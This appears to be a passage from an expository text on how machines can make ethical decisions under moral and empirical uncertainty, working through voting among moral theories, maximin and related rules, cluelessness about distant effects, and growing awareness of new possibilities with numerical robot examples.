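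### The Lost Insulin problem

The library makes one choice, but many machines must plan several steps ahead. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to such plans with a multi-moral Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The multi-moral version adds several moral theories, each with its own way of judging what happens, and a ranking of the theories.

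The test case is the Lost Insulin problem. Hal needs insulin and has none, but his neighbour does. The agent can take the neighbour's insulin at once or wait. Hal has a 16% chance of surviving two hours of waiting. With each death counted as −10, waiting twice has an expected utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Taking the insulin has four possible results, which together give an expected utility of −5.

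| Result of taking the insulin | Probability | Utility | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | −1.5 |
| Only the neighbour dies | 0.15 | −10 | −1.5 |
| Both die | 0.10 | −20 | −2 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −5 |

A planner can also consider mixed plans, such as waiting one hour and then taking the insulin if Hal is still alive. If the danger is the same in each hour, he has a 40% chance of surviving the first, so this plan scores 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. A utilitarian agent should therefore act at once.

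If the agent also has an absolute duty not to steal, its choice depends on how that duty ranks against utilitarianism. If utilitarianism ranks higher, the agent takes the insulin. If the duty ranks higher, the agent waits, and would wait even if Hal were certain to die. If they rank equally, the agent can apply the 2023 rules to the same numbers. Taking the insulin always involves theft, so its acceptability is 0. Waiting is open to attack only if Hal dies, so its acceptability is 0.16, and the agent waits.

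The equal ranking is more flexible when the duty itself is in doubt. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the neighbour would agree, in which case taking the insulin isn't theft. Under the equal ranking, the acceptability of taking it rises to 0.9, and the agent takes it. If the duty is ranked first, the Paralysis Problem returns, because a 10% risk of theft is still worse than none, so the agent waits and Hal probably dies.

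Ranking the theories also prevents compromise between them. If utilitarianism ranks first, the agent steals when Hal's chance of surviving the wait is 49% and waits when it is 51%, however serious the theft is. Somebody also has to choose the ranking without help from the calculation.

### Letting the theories vote

An engineer can give each theory a credence, a degree of belief that it is correct, instead of ranking the theories. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. She could divide the money in proportion to her credences. A machine often can't divide its action this way, for example when it must either take the insulin or leave it.

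Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, study how theories could share control of such decisions. They trained agents in simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. With five people in that group, the two theories give these scores:

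| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The obvious method is to multiply each score by the theory's credence and add the results. With equal credences, diverting the trolley scores −1.5, while doing nothing and pushing each score −2.5, so the agent diverts. But the scale of the deontological scores is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten leaves deontology's preferences unchanged, yet doing nothing now scores highest, at −2.5, compared with −6 for diverting and −20.5 for pushing.

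Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores. In their first method, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a separate learning agent with an equal budget of votes to spend for or against actions. Each agent's votes count in proportion to its theory's credence. The agents learn to vote tactically. The agent for whichever theory has slightly more credence spends its whole budget on its favourite option, so the system always pushes the man or does nothing and never chooses the compromise. In the ordinary trolley problem, the theory with more credence wins regardless of how many people are in danger. When the agents faced two dilemmas on one budget, without knowing the stakes of the second, they did save some votes in less serious cases.

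Their second method, variance voting, computes the votes directly from each theory's scores by subtracting the theory's average score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores vary. If the case above is the only decision, diverting wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%, and multiplying one theory's scores by ten has no effect.

Variance voting can take the stakes into account because it averages the variance over all the situations the agent may face. Suppose an agent has equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, and is equally likely to face a trolley problem with two people on the main track or with ten. The next table gives the difference between the two options under each theory, divided by the standard deviation. In the last row, both problems also include a "doomsday" button, which has a score of −300 under utilitarianism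 and −10 under deontology.

| Situation | Utilitarian vote for throwing the switch | Deontological vote against | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in danger | 0.31 | 2.00 | Don't throw |
| Ten people in danger | 2.81 | 2.00 | Throw |
| Ten people in danger, with the doomsday button | 0.06 | 0.22 | Don't throw |

Pressing the button is never the best choice under either theory, but making it available reverses the decision about the switch. The button's very low score increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and ten becomes almost negligible by comparison. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their trained agents, and Nash voting avoided it.

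Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without an element of chance can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter dictates the result. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences but doesn't ignore irrelevant options. So if a machine's list of options is incomplete, discovering an option it would never choose can change its choice among the others.

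The engineer also needs a source for the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected. In research that TU Delft describes, Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus instead use people's choices to sort them into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. These classes then represent an AI system's moral uncertainty. Either way, the credences stay the same from one decision to the next.

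### Should confidence in a theory depend on the situation?

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that fixed credences are a mistake. Surveys ask people about simplified dilemmas, but a theory that works well on those may work badly in real situations. Szabo and Modgil would give less credence to utilitarianism when an action's later consequences are very uncertain or the machine has little time to calculate them, and less to theories based on fixed rules when the situation is new. For instance, someone who wrote a rule against vehicles in a park might not have foreseen an ambulance coming for an injured person.

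The main example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade. It can deal with only one of two burning rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism favours the left room by a score of 1 to 0, while deontology favours the right room by 3 to 0.

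FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Its forecast about the blockade is unreliable, so the utilitarian judgement of the left room gets a reliability of 0.1, while the other judgements get 1. One of Szabo and Modgil's formulas multiplies each credence by the reliability and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the left room, this gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, which become 0.13 and 0.87. A more cautious formula takes the smaller of the credence and the reliability before rescaling, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The credences for the right room don't change.

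With the cautious formula, the left room scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient. It would make the same choice with the original credences, which give the left room a score of only 0.6. The adjustment would change the choice if the right room scored 1 instead of 3 under deontology. FROBO would then choose the insulin with fixed credences, by 0.6 to 0.4, but the patient with adjusted credences, by 0.4 to 0.2.

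This proposal is more sensitive than Ecoffet and Lehman's voting to what the machine can reliably predict. It helps less with the problem of scale, since FROBO's choice depends on comparing a utilitarian 1 with a deontological 3. Unlike variance voting, it can also choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In another version of the example, two forms of utilitarianism both prefer the left room, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. The second form uses a simple rule about saving lives to judge the right room, and limited computing power doesn't affect that judgement. After the adjustment, the right room wins by 2.61 to 2.2.

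Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall, although they had the higher rate in most of the largest departments. This happened mainly because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. But the overall rate was the misleading figure, so the comparison could equally suggest that FROBO's combined score is misleading.

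A better defence would be that both theories prefer the left room because of the same unreliable forecast. But the formula doesn't capture this, because it multiplies both credences for the left room by 0.1 and then rescales them back to 0.6 and 0.4. The left room's score is still 2.2, as if the forecast were reliable. The same happens if a situation is so new that the rules are as unreliable as the forecasts.

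It is also unclear what the adjusted numbers mean. Uncertainty about the blockade is factual, and a utilitarian can deal with it by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes. It isn't evidence that utilitarianism is false. The adjustment makes more sense if the numbers measure how far the machine should rely on a method. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) take a similar view in *Bounded Morality*, treating ethical theories as efficient strategies for different kinds of problem, given limited resources, rather than as competing accounts of moral truth.

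### Outcomes that nobody listed

Hypothetical retrospection is limited by the branches it is given, which is a more basic problem than the choice of ranking or credences. Kolker and colleagues' 2023 program builds its arguments from branches that someone has already supplied, so an outcome missing from them can't be used to attack any argument.

Suppose, in the Lost Insulin problem, that the neighbour's daughter depends on the same supply and has a 40% chance of dying without it. Her risk adds −4 to the expected utility of taking the insulin, for a total of −9, so waiting is now slightly better at −8.4. But if the model leaves out the daughter, no branch contains her death, and a utilitarian agent still scores taking the insulin at −5. The agent finds this acceptable from every ending in the model, but it hasn't checked the endings in which she dies.

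A planner that generated its own branches could find a harmful sequence of events that the engineer had overlooked, but only if the model included each event. Hansson's advice to look for the future in which an action is hardest to defend has the same limit, because one can search only futures one can describe.

*Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* proposes a five-step procedure. The first step is to look for arguments that rest on the mere possibility that an action has some consequence, including arguments that point in opposite directions. The second uses scientific evaluation to refute some of these arguments or make them more specific. The third checks whether an equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. The fourth assesses how serious the possibility is, which can depend on whether the effect would be new or unlimited in space or time. In the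 fifth, the decision-maker looks for an action that will be defensible in retrospect. A machine could follow the same order, but for the first step it would need a source of possibilities other than its own list of branches.

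## What should a machine do when no probabilities can be justified?

Kolker and colleagues' retrospection program needs a probability for every branch, but under ambiguity nobody can justify one. Decision theorists have several rules for this case, which can give different answers even for a very simple choice.

Suppose a rescue robot reaches a patient who has fallen onto a mountain ledge and may have broken his neck. It can carry him down to an ambulance or keep him still until a specialist team arrives. If his neck is intact, moving him gets his other injuries treated early, which is worth 10. If it is broken, moving him damages his spinal cord, which is worth −16. Waiting leaves him cold and in pain, which is worth −5 either way. The few studies of such falls disagree, so the robot can justify only a range, from 0.3 to 0.7, for the probability that his neck is intact.

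Four rules are available:

- **Maximin:** choose the act whose worst result is least bad.
- **Minimax regret:** an act's regret in a state is the gap between its result and the best result any act gives in that state. Choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.
- **Maximin expected utility:** calculate each act's expected utility under every probability in the range, and choose the act whose lowest figure is highest.
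- **The permissive rule:** permit any act that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the range.

| | State one | State two | Worst result | Largest regret | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 10 | −16 | −16 | 11 | −8.2 |
| Wait | −5 | −5 | −5 | 15 | −5 |

If p is the probability of state one, moving has an expected utility of 10p − 16(1 − p), or 26p − 16. This rises from −8.2 at p = 0.3 to 2.2 at p = 0.7, and passes −5 at about p = 0.42. Maximin and maximin expected utility favour waiting, while minimax regret favours moving. The permissive rule allows either, because the range of p includes values on both sides of 0.42.

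### Caution as a moral rule

Maximin requires the least information. It uses no probabilities, only a ranking of the results, so it works even if nobody knows how much worse a damaged spinal cord is than a cold night. It also has some moral appeal as a rule for a machine that imposes risks on people, because it gives full weight to each act's worst result. But it ignores every other result. Suppose moving the patient would save his life (1,000) if his neck is intact and would be worth −6 if it is broken. Maximin would still leave him on the ledge, because the worst result of moving him is one point lower than the worst result of leaving him there.

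Minimax regret does account for the benefit that waiting gives up. Unlike Hansson's negative retrospection, it measures regret with hindsight. Its weakness is that the choice between two acts can depend on a third. Suppose the robot could also fix the patient's head in a surgical frame, which is worth 5 if his neck is broken and −20 if it isn't. The best result if his neck is broken is now 5, so the largest regret for moving him rises to 21. The largest regret is still 15 for waiting and is 30 for the frame, so the robot now waits instead of moving him, even though it rejects the frame. The doomsday button caused the same kind of reversal in variance voting.

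Maximin expected utility uses the available evidence. If the range shrinks to one probability, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility, and if the range runs from 0 to 1, it becomes maximin. The rule can also account for the choices Ellsberg described. However, the decision may depend on the exact limits of the range, and evidence too poor to justify a probability may also be too poor to justify those limits. For example, with a lower limit of 0.45 instead of 0.3, moving the patient has a lowest expected utility of −4.3, and the robot moves the patient.

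The rule also judges each act by the probability least favourable to it. It would assess moving the patient as if the neck were probably broken, and using the frame as if the neck were probably intact. One can defend this as protecting people from risks they didn't choose, but here any harm from waiting falls on the same patient.

The permissive rule doesn't favour caution, and it leaves room for the patient's own wishes. But it may permit each step of a foolish sequence. Suppose the danger comes only on the last stretch of the path, and each change of direction lowers the score by one point because of the delay. The robot may set off, turn back, set off again and turn back again, since some probability in the range supports each step. After four changes of direction, the patient is back on the ledge with a score of −9, whereas waiting from the start would have scored −5.

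In *Cluelessness*, Greaves discusses a slightly more liberal version of the permissive rule. It permits an act unless some single alternative beats it under every probability. The two versions agree when there are two acts, but can differ when there are three. If waiting were worth −6 and the frame were available, at least one of moving and the frame would beat waiting at each probability, so the permissive rule would forbid waiting. The liberal version would allow it, because neither alternative alone beats waiting at every probability.

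### When remote harms decide everything

Critics of extreme caution object that it lets far-fetched dangers determine the decision. Suppose the engineer adds a state in which a rockfall hits the ledge before the specialists arrive, so that waiting scores −1,000 and moving scores 10. Under maximin, the robot now moves the patient, however unlikely the rockfall is. If the engineer adds another state in which the path collapses under the robot, so that moving scores −1,001 and waiting −5, the robot goes back to waiting, and the state of the patient's neck no longer affects the decision.

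Minimax regret has a similar problem, since these two states produce regrets of 1,010 for waiting and 996 for moving, far larger than the original 15 and 11. Maximin expected utility avoids this problem only if someone can justify a low upper limit on the remote probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of a rockfall lowers the score for waiting by about 0.001, but a range extending to 5% lowers it by about 50.

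Environmental policy contains a milder form of caution, the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version still allows people to consider costs. A stronger version forbids any act that might lead to catastrophe. Once the table contains the rockfall and the collapsing path, it would forbid both moving and waiting. A usable version therefore needs some test of which dangers are credible enough to count.

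*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a learning agent that applies maximin expected utility to a set of possible models of its world. If it is pessimistic enough, the agent will avoid causing unprecedented events of a specified class, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, and nobody has to define which events are bad. It still learns to do at least as well as a mentor. But it judges safety by precedent, so it would also avoid an unprecedented good, such as the first use of a new treatment. The agent is also an idealisation that no computer could run except with very simple models.

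### Not knowing what others will do

Sometimes a machine has no probabilities for what other agents will do. Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, study planners that are given the starting situation and the effects of every action, but not the actions others will take. The planners' values are formulas in linear temporal logic, which can require something to hold at every step of a plan or at its end. The planners rank these values by importance and compare plans by how many of the most important values they satisfy, using lower ranks only to break ties.

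An optimistic planner judges a plan by the best outcome that other agents' actions could produce, while a pessimistic planner judges it by the worst. The pessimistic approach amounts to maximin with ranked values instead of utilities. In one example, a childcare robot called Rob has some toys to share between two children, Adam and Beth. The most important value is that each child ends up with a toy, followed by not taking toys from others, and then equal shares.

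Pessimism doesn't help Rob choose, because every plan has an equally bad worst case, even a plan in which Rob snatches a toy from a child. Whatever Rob does, Adam might block it by grabbing at the same toys while Beth moves other toys around in the most harmful way. Optimism does count against snatching, because snatching breaks the second value even if the children behave perfectly.

In another example, any of several agents can empty a bin. An optimistic planner rates doing nothing as highly as emptying the bin, because another agent might do it. A pessimistic planner empties the bin, because it's possible that no other agent will.

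Grandi and colleagues propose that planners also consider what they might be blamed for. An agent is passively blameworthy for violating a value if it could have prevented the violation, given what the others did. It is actively blameworthy if its plan made an avoidable violation certain, whatever the others did. Doing nothing about the bin risks passive blame. Snatching a toy brings both kinds, but if Beth snatches a toy and Rob doesn't, Rob isn't to blame.

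This works well in both examples, but it isn't yet a complete rule, because Grandi and colleagues don't define how to rank plans by blame. Options can also tie. Suppose two robots can each save one of two casualties and cannot communicate. If both go to the same casualty, each robot could have saved the other casualty, so either choice risks passive blame for one death. Doing nothing is worse because it risks blame for either death, but blame doesn't determine which casualty a robot should try to save.

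*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) applies similar ideas to cases where agents also have only partial information about the starting situation. It suggests adding beliefs about what other agents are likely to do, which would help if, for example, the other robot usually goes to the nearest casualty.

### Effects too distant to estimate

The robot's table leaves out most of the consequences of its choice. Carrying the patient down changes when the ambulance leaves, which holds up other drivers for a few seconds. Greaves gives the similar example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays many other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly an effect of helping the old lady.

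In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used such effects to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller quotes Lenman's main example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In about 100 BC, a bandit called Richard spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so by consequentialist standards perhaps Richard should have killed her.

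MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out an argument against consequentialism. Many acts affect who will exist, which has vast effects that are impossible to trace. The foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, people can hardly ever tell whether an act is right. This would apply even to Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust, which also changed who would later exist. But that decision was plainly wrong, so the argument concludes that consequentialism must be false.

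One reply is that effects fade with time. Greaves rejects this because the number of changed lives is likely to grow with each generation. Shiller defends a version of it for a world where some events are genuinely a matter of chance. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the odds of drawing it afterwards. Similarly, sparing Angie may have made Hitler himself possible while hardly changing the probability that somebody like him would come to power. The argument depends on chance events being common, and Shiller leaves open whether there are any.

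Another reply is that the good and bad effects cancel out, but a sum of random gains and losses tends to move further from zero as more are added. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero. That could easily outweigh the benefit of helping one person across a road.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves argues that the unforeseeable gains and losses cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which refusing to help her does. If the two stories have the same probability, they don't affect which act has the higher expected utility, so the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

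Lenman had objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle gives contradictory answers. If a book's colour is unknown, the probability that it is red is 1/2 when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when they are ten different colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since the statistics of medical trials depend on similar assumptions. Nobody has stated the restriction exactly, but two stories that match in every detail seem a clear case for equal probabilities.

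In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to think each act would have better distant effects than the alternative, but no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Estimates of its benefits count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign aid might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving each side a probability of one half.

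She considers representing this kind of ignorance with a set of probabilities, so the choice of decision rule matters again. Suppose the direct benefit of the nets is 10, the expected value of their indirect effects is anywhere from −100 to 100, and doing nothing scores 0. The nets' expected total is then between −90 and 110. Maximin expected utility rejects the nets, while the permissive rule allows either choice. Minimax regret, applied to the two extremes, favours the nets, because the largest regret is 90 for distributing them and 110 for doing nothing. If the lower limit for the indirect effects were −125, minimax regret would also reject the nets.

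Greaves also discusses a restrictive rule, which permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any of the probabilities. In this case, it permits neither act. She is more drawn to a rule that leaves it indeterminate whether either act is permissible, because this captures why such choices feel so uncomfortable. That explanation may be right, but a machine would still need some way to choose.

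She notes that ordinary decisions, such as which job to take, have the same structure, yet few people find them paralysing. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, is more optimistic about attempts to do good in the near term. He distinguishes causes that work in many different circumstances, such as flipping a light switch, from those that depend on countless details, such as the old lady's crossing leading to somebody's birth. Most cases of harmless cluelessness involve the second kind, because so many other details matter just as much. The indirect effects of bednets on population are harder to dismiss this way, since saving children could affect population size in many different circumstances.

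### Total consequences and duties

A machine can't rank acts by their total actual consequences because it can't find out what those consequences are. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there may be no fact about what some of those consequences would be. Suppose you help an old lady instead of going to the pub. Which children would have been born if you had gone to the pub depends on chance events that never took place, or on the exact millisecond at which you would have arrived. If nothing settles those details, there is no fact about which act would have had the better total. Hájek considers whether consequentialists could rely on short-term consequences or on probabilities instead.

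In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. This argument defends consequentialism as a theory of what makes acts right, but it doesn't give a machine a way to choose.

Ranking acts by expected totals is more practical. In cases of simple cluelessness, the engineer can leave out distant effects because they don't change the difference between the acts' expected totals. In complex cases, leaving them out amounts to a guess. A program that scores the bednets at 10 treats the effects of population growth as zero, although neither side of the argument believes they are zero.

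Machines that follow duties can avoid some of this problem. A robot that must never lie can check whether it believes a statement without predicting the statement's long-term effects. But a duty not to cause harm depends on effects, and MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The paralysis argument* that cluelessness about long-term effects is an even greater problem for theories with such duties than for consequentialism.

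In one thought experiment, rolling a pair of enchanted dice earns you a dollar and will either save a life or kill somebody, and you have no reason to think one more likely than the other. Most duty-based theories treat reasons against harming people as stronger than reasons to benefit them. If killing counts twice as heavily as saving, each roll has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 lives, so you shouldn't roll for a dollar. Driving to the supermarket is similar, because its distant effects include causing some fatal accidents and preventing others. A consequentialist can let these cancel in expectation, but someone who gives extra weight to harm can't, and should apparently do as little as possible.

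MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and count it against the theories. They are unconvinced by several replies, including that unforeseeable harms don't count and that other people's voluntary acts break the chain of responsibility. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper mentions another objection, that someone who sits still also affects the far future. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. But Friederich argues that attempts to do this are hard to predict and prone to backfire.

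An engineer could still limit the rescue robot's duty to harms it can foresee, so that it could act without accounting for every future traffic accident. This seems a reasonable limit for a machine, whether or not it is correct as a moral theory. But if the robot also had a duty to do good, as most moral theories require, it would still face complex cluelessness, because it would have to judge whether something like the bednets does good overall.

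## How can a machine allow for possibilities it has not represented?

The charity in Greaves's bednets example knows what people are arguing about, even if nobody can quantify it. A machine cannot assign even a range of probabilities to a possibility it has never represented.

Suppose a patient develops a rash an hour after taking a medicine. The hospital robot's model contains only two possible causes, allergy with a probability of 2/3 and infection with a probability of 1/3. In fact, the batch of medicine is contaminated. Two more patients on the same medicine then develop the same rash, which has a chance of 0.001 if the first patient is allergic and 0.004 if she has an infection. Bayes' rule multiplies each cause's probability by the chance of the evidence under that cause, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of infection rises to 2/3. The evidence fits both causes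 badly, but it only shifts probability from allergy to infection, and the robot keeps handing out the medicine.

More patients with rashes would not help, because contamination has no prior probability for Bayes' rule to revise. If the engineer had given contamination a prior probability of 10%, with allergy at 60% and infection at 30%, and had put the chance of three matching rashes under contamination at 50%, the probability of contamination would have risen to 97%.

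### Splitting a possibility or adding one

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways awareness can grow. In their example, a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether her rent will go up. If she realises that her landlord might sell, she adds a possibility that excludes the others, which they call expansion. If she realises that interest rates also matter, she splits each possibility on her list into versions with higher and lower rates, which they call refinement.

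The robot's awareness grows by expansion when somebody adds contamination to its list of causes. It grows by refinement when the robot learns that some infections are contagious and splits its 1/3 probability of infection into, say, 1/4 for the non-contagious kind and 1/12 for the contagious kind. The total probability of infection stays the same, but the decision may change. If putting a contagious patient in a shared room has a value of −600, putting this patient in one now carries an expected loss of 50 that was missing from the robot's earlier table.

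### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for revising probabilities when awareness grows. If A and B exclude each other, the ratio between their probabilities should stay the same:

```
P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B)
```

P is the probability before the discovery, and P+ is the probability after it. If contamination has a probability of 0.1, the other two causes share the remaining 0.9 in the same proportion as before.

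| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Infection | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| Contamination | Not represented | 0.1 |

This reverses ordinary updating. If a laboratory then cleared the batch, Bayes' rule would return the 0.1 to the other causes in proportion, restoring them to 2/3 and 1/3. This way of making room for a new cause is appealing because it changes no more than it has to. Learning that batches can be contaminated seems to have no bearing on whether allergy is more likely than infection.

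However, the rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and the decision may depend on that. Suppose the values are those from Ben's choice of drugs: 100 for continuing with a clean batch, −900 for continuing with a contaminated one and 80 for withdrawing the medicine. The tipping point is again a 2% probability of contamination, so the robot continues if contamination gets 1% and withdraws the medicine if it gets 10%. In both cases allergy remains twice as likely as infection, as the rule requires. More generally, Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in a comment also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, showed that the theory permits arbitrary reversals of preference between the available actions when new consequences come to light. Building in the rule therefore gives the robot's probabilities some stability but does not guarantee that its choices will be stable.

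A discovery can also eliminate an old possibility. For instance, the laboratory report that identifies the contaminant might also rule out infection. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the theory to allow for such cases.

### When the ratio should change

Steele and Stefánsson argue that keeping the ratios isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, which hadn't occurred to you. You now think an affair is less likely relative to the possibility that the two are just warm friends.

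Some invented numbers show how this happens.

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Warm friends, no party | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Warm friends planning a party | Not considered | 0.4 |
| Mere acquaintances | 0.1 | 0.06 |

An affair was twice as likely as warm friendship, but it is now only about three-fifths as likely, because the party belongs with just one of the two old explanations.

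A defender could reply that the ratios should hold only among the possibilities on the original list. In the table, if there is no party, an affair is still twice as likely as warm friendship. Steele and Stefánsson call this weaker rule Awareness Rigidity and reject it too, using an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe every such coin has a lion on the tails side. Heads and "lion" each have a probability of 1/2. You then learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. The probability of tails is still 1/2, so the probability of "lion" must fall below 1/2, while that of heads stays the same.

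The robot could make the same mistake with more serious results. Suppose it has always treated "infection" and "needs an antibiotic" as equivalent, and then learns that some infections are viral. The probability of "infection" should stay at 1/3, but the probability of "needs an antibiotic" should fall, perhaps to 1/4. If the robot kept the old ratio between "allergy" and "needs an antibiotic", it would prescribe too many antibiotics.

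Another possible defence is to divide the change into two steps. The new possibility is first added with all the old ratios intact, and separate learning then alters them. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because nothing seems to prompt the second step. That step is easier to justify for a program, because once an engineer has added contamination to the list of causes, the program can check how well each stored observation fits the longer list. It can do this only if it has kept the observations and not just the probabilities derived from them.

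Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule identifies which beliefs an agent should keep when it becomes aware of new possibilities. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities can stay the same if the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them, but someone has to judge whether it is. The philosopher Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that researchers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

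### An entry for "something else"

The engineer could instead give the robot's list an extra entry from the start, for causes other than allergy and infection. Philosophers call this a catch-all. Many have rejected it, arguing that nobody can say how probable an unspecified possibility is.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) replies that one can know a good deal about a possibility without being able to describe it. Suppose somebody who knows only of novels and poetry collections receives a wrapped book from a friend who loves experimental literature. She has good reason to think it is neither. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed likewise has some reason to expect that the right one has not yet been proposed. Familiar possibilities can be harder to judge than the catch-all "something else", as when the recipient has no idea whether her friend prefers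 novels or poems.

De Canson treats every growth in awareness as a refinement. When the recipient first hears of short stories, her catch-all, "something else", splits into "short stories" and "something else again", while "novel" and "poems" remain as they were. De Canson argues that standard probability theory requires the catch-all, because anyone who can consider a statement must also be able to consider its negation. Leaving the catch-all out of the robot's list amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

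Steele and Stefánsson object that nobody can have in mind all the other ways the world might be, and that people who don't suspect they are missing anything don't reason with a catch-all for possibilities they haven't considered. They accept a narrower catch-all for people who do expect surprises, covering only what those people suspect they have left out. The dispute matters more for describing human thought than for building a robot, since an engineer can add a catch-all to the robot's set of possibilities.

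The catch-all entry is harder to use than to add, because updating it requires an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the cause were something else. Suppose the catch-all starts at 0.1 and the three patients develop their rashes. If the rashes had a 0.05 chance of occurring under "something else", the catch-all rises to 74%, which is a strong reason to doubt the robot's model. If the chance was 0.002, the catch-all stays at 10%. The engineer has to choose between such figures without knowing which causes the entry covers.

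### What is an unknown outcome worth?

A decision also requires a value for the unknown outcome. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) extend their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they don't yet know about. They add a consequence called x, meaning "none of the above", to the list of known ones. In their example, a patient chooses between an established medicine and a newly approved one that did better in trials. Each can succeed, fail or lead to x, such as a long-term side effect nobody has thought of. The two medicines therefore have nine possible combinations of results, only four of which don't include x. The patient gives the established medicine no chance of leading to x because it has been in use for so long.

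Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The established medicine succeeds 70% of the time. The new one succeeds 80% of the time, fails 15% of the time and leads to an unforeseen outcome x, with utility u(x), in the remaining 5%. The established medicine has an expected utility of 0.7 and the new one 0.8 + 0.05 × u(x). The patient should therefore prefer the new medicine unless u(x) is below −2, meaning that the unforeseen outcome is much worse than a failed treatment.

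Karni and Vierø infer u(x) from people's choices. If someone would bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed but takes the established one, fear of the unknown could explain why. A high value of u(x) would show excitement about the unknown instead. The number measures a person's attitude to surprises, not a forecast of how good or bad they will be.

A robot has no such attitude to discover, so a designer has to write the number in, and it's unclear whose attitude it should represent. A patient who has run out of treatments may welcome a surprise that a healthy volunteer would dread. The number also has to cover everything from a harmless change of skin colour to a death. In Karni and Vierø's theory, actions can differ in how likely they are to lead to x, but x has the same utility whichever action leads to it, which is questionable in moral cases. When a conservationist uproots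 cactuses by hand, the worst surprise is probably an injured back, but if she releases a moth, the worst surprise could be the loss of a native species.

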